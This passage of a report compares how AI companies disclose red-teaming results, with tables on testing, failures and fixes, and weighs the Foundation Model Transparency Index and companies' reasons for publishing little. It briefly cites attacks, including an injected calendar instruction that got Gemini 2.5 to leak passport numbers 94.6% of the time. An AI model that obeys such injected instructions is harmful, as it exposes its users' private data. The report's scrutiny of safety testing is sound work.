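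| IBM | Granite, with and without a guardrail | Internal testers and partners; time not given | Partly; the models and ARES are public, but the attacks are not |
| Apple | Models and individual features | Internal and external testers; time not given | No |
| Block | Its employees' laptops, through goose | Internal team; about five days for the first attempt | Partly; goose is public, but the result depended on Block's staff |

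The second table covers what each company disclosed about the results.

| Company | Failures | Fixes and retests | Testing software or data released | Main accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Case studies without rates | One fix in the case studies; no retest described | PyRIT | January 2025 |
| Google | Rates for each attack and defence | New training, then new attacks | None described in the paper | May 2025 |
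| NVIDIA | None described | None described | garak | Around 2025 |
| Meta | Rates for many tests | Several fixes, some with new attacks | CyberSecEval and others | Three reports in 2026 |
| Amazon | A few, mainly on dangerous capabilities | Repeated tests during training, shown only in charts | Strands Agents | With major models |
| Salesforce | Number of findings, without details | One percentage reduction without a starting rate | CRMArena-Pro | Irregular |
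| IBM | One jailbreak rate and benchmark scores | No retest described | ARES | Irregular |
| Apple | Violation rates in 2024 only | A fix for summaries, without a new rate | None described | 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Block | One operation from start to finish | Several fixes; no retest described | None; goose is the product itself | One main account |

ServiceNow and Tencent have described too little about attacks on their own products to fill in most of these columns.

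Few companies report how much effort went into the attacks. Meta gives the hours its outside testers worked, and Google gives query counts. For example, TAP used 2,160 queries to find the instruction that stole passport numbers from Gemini 2.5 through the calendar 94.6% of the time. Microsoft's figure of over 80 operations is much less informative, because an operation could last an afternoon or several months.

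Google and Meta also provide the best evidence about fixes, because both adapted their attacks to the changed models instead of only replaying old attacks. Amazon may have retested more often than either, but it published too few figures to show how much Nova improved.

Even when a company publishes regularly, readers can't follow its progress if it stops reporting some results, as both Apple and Meta have done.

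### Who publishes more?

Microsoft's account has the widest range of practical lessons. Its team has attacked 100 products, so it can recognise patterns that the developers of a single product would miss, such as how often ordinary security flaws matter more than the model. Salesforce could probably write a similar account from its own findings.

Block describes one attack in more depth than any of Microsoft's case studies does. It explains why its first attempts failed, how an employee came to run the malicious program and how the defenders noticed. Most of Microsoft's case studies end with the testers' description of the problem.

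Meta has published the widest range of measured results. Its April report covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, manual attacks and the difference between the model and the product, and compares Muse Spark with three competitors. None of the main accounts from Microsoft, Google or NVIDIA does all of this. Meta's conclusions are sometimes too favorable to the company, but readers can see this from the numbers it published.

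Google's results are narrower than Meta's but in some ways more useful to engineers. Meta's figures show that Muse Spark 1.1 resists injected instructions better than its predecessor did. Google's paper also shows how much each defence helped, how much an attack cost and what happened when the attacker adapted, so a developer who wants to protect an email assistant would probably learn more from it.

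NVIDIA provides a good definition of red teaming, an analysis of testers' methods and a useful tool, but far less evidence about its own models than Apple's 2024 paper provides about Apple's.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside measure of how much AI developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. The average score was about 41, and IBM's 95 was the highest in the Index's three years.

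Five of the indicators concern risks. The table shows which of them IBM, Amazon and Meta met.

| What the company discloses | IBM | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results for most of those risks at release | Yes | No | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | Yes | No | No |
| Outside testers before release, and the terms of their work | Yes | No | No |
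| All parties it contracted to evaluate risks | Yes | Yes | No |

Google met one of the five criteria, OpenAI and Anthropic met three each, and the average for all 13 companies was 32%. IBM was the only company with a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

IBM's perfect score doesn't mean it published the best red teaming. The Index's sample answer for the indicator on test results lists average attack success rates on HarmBench, so a company could meet that indicator without looking for new attacks. IBM promotes its top ranking on the same page as its claim about adaptive red teaming, but the ranking is not evidence for IBM's 0.03% jailbreak rate.

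Stanford CRFM, which publishes the scored reports, says Amazon didn't get the point for test results because it had figures for only two of its five categories of risk, and none for fairness, robustness or privacy. A company that listed fewer risks could have earned the point with the same results.

Amazon claims in its service card that Nova models responded safely to over 90% of about 2,400 harmful prompts. Up to about 240 responses could therefore have been unsafe, and Amazon doesn't describe them. Amazon also named its outside testers and confirmed that it paid them, but it didn't disclose terms such as who decides what they may publish.

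Meta's score is out of date. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* covers Llama 4, for which Meta published no results from its assessment of the remaining risks and named no outside testers. The Muse Spark reports include these results and name outside testers for many of the risks, so Meta would probably score higher now.

The Index assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, the model that Shi and colleagues had attacked thoroughly. Their work did little to raise Google's score, probably because it covered only one kind of risk. A few figures on most risks earn more credit in the Index than a detailed study of one.

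The Index also can't show whether Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA publish more than other companies. Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to take part, as did Apple and Adobe, so it has no scores for them. Google scored no higher than Meta on risks and lower than Amazon.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the forms. After seeing their initial scores, companies could correct or add to their answers, and their totals rose by almost 10 points on average. The average score was 17 points lower than in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, so these changes may explain part of the fall. A journal published the paper in 2026 under the same title (Wan and colleagues), but there appears to be no 2026 edition of the Index.

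### Why do companies publish so little?

One company said it didn't take part in the Index because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and another said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues don't identify which company gave which reason.

The argument about selling to businesses is weak, since the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all do so. Business customers also have more use for test results than most people, because they have to decide what an assistant may access. Being too busy is a better excuse for not answering 100 questions within a few weeks than for withholding red-team results the company has already collected.

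Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also worry about lawsuits. Good scores for a model's abilities help to sell it, while a published list of its failures could help a customer who sues. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' explanation, not something the companies told them. Fear of lawsuits would better explain why companies don't publish known problems they haven't fixed than why they don't publish those they have.

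Security is a stronger reason not to publish, but as with bug bounties, it mainly justifies a delay. Google published examples of the attack texts in its paper after training a newer model to resist such attacks. Microsoft's case studies show that a company can also explain an attack without giving the exact prompt or naming the product.

A company can repeat an attack to estimate how often it works, much as Microsoft repeated its prompts to the image generator. A percentage from a few days of improvised attacks could be misleading, however. Some red teamers would still object to publishing such rates at all. NVIDIA doesn't see measurement as the goal, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that harm can be subjective.

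A company that publishes only a short account of its red teaming may still have tested well. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) accepts that companies may do effective work privately, but warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Customers can't tell effective testing from security theater if the company says only that it tested its product.
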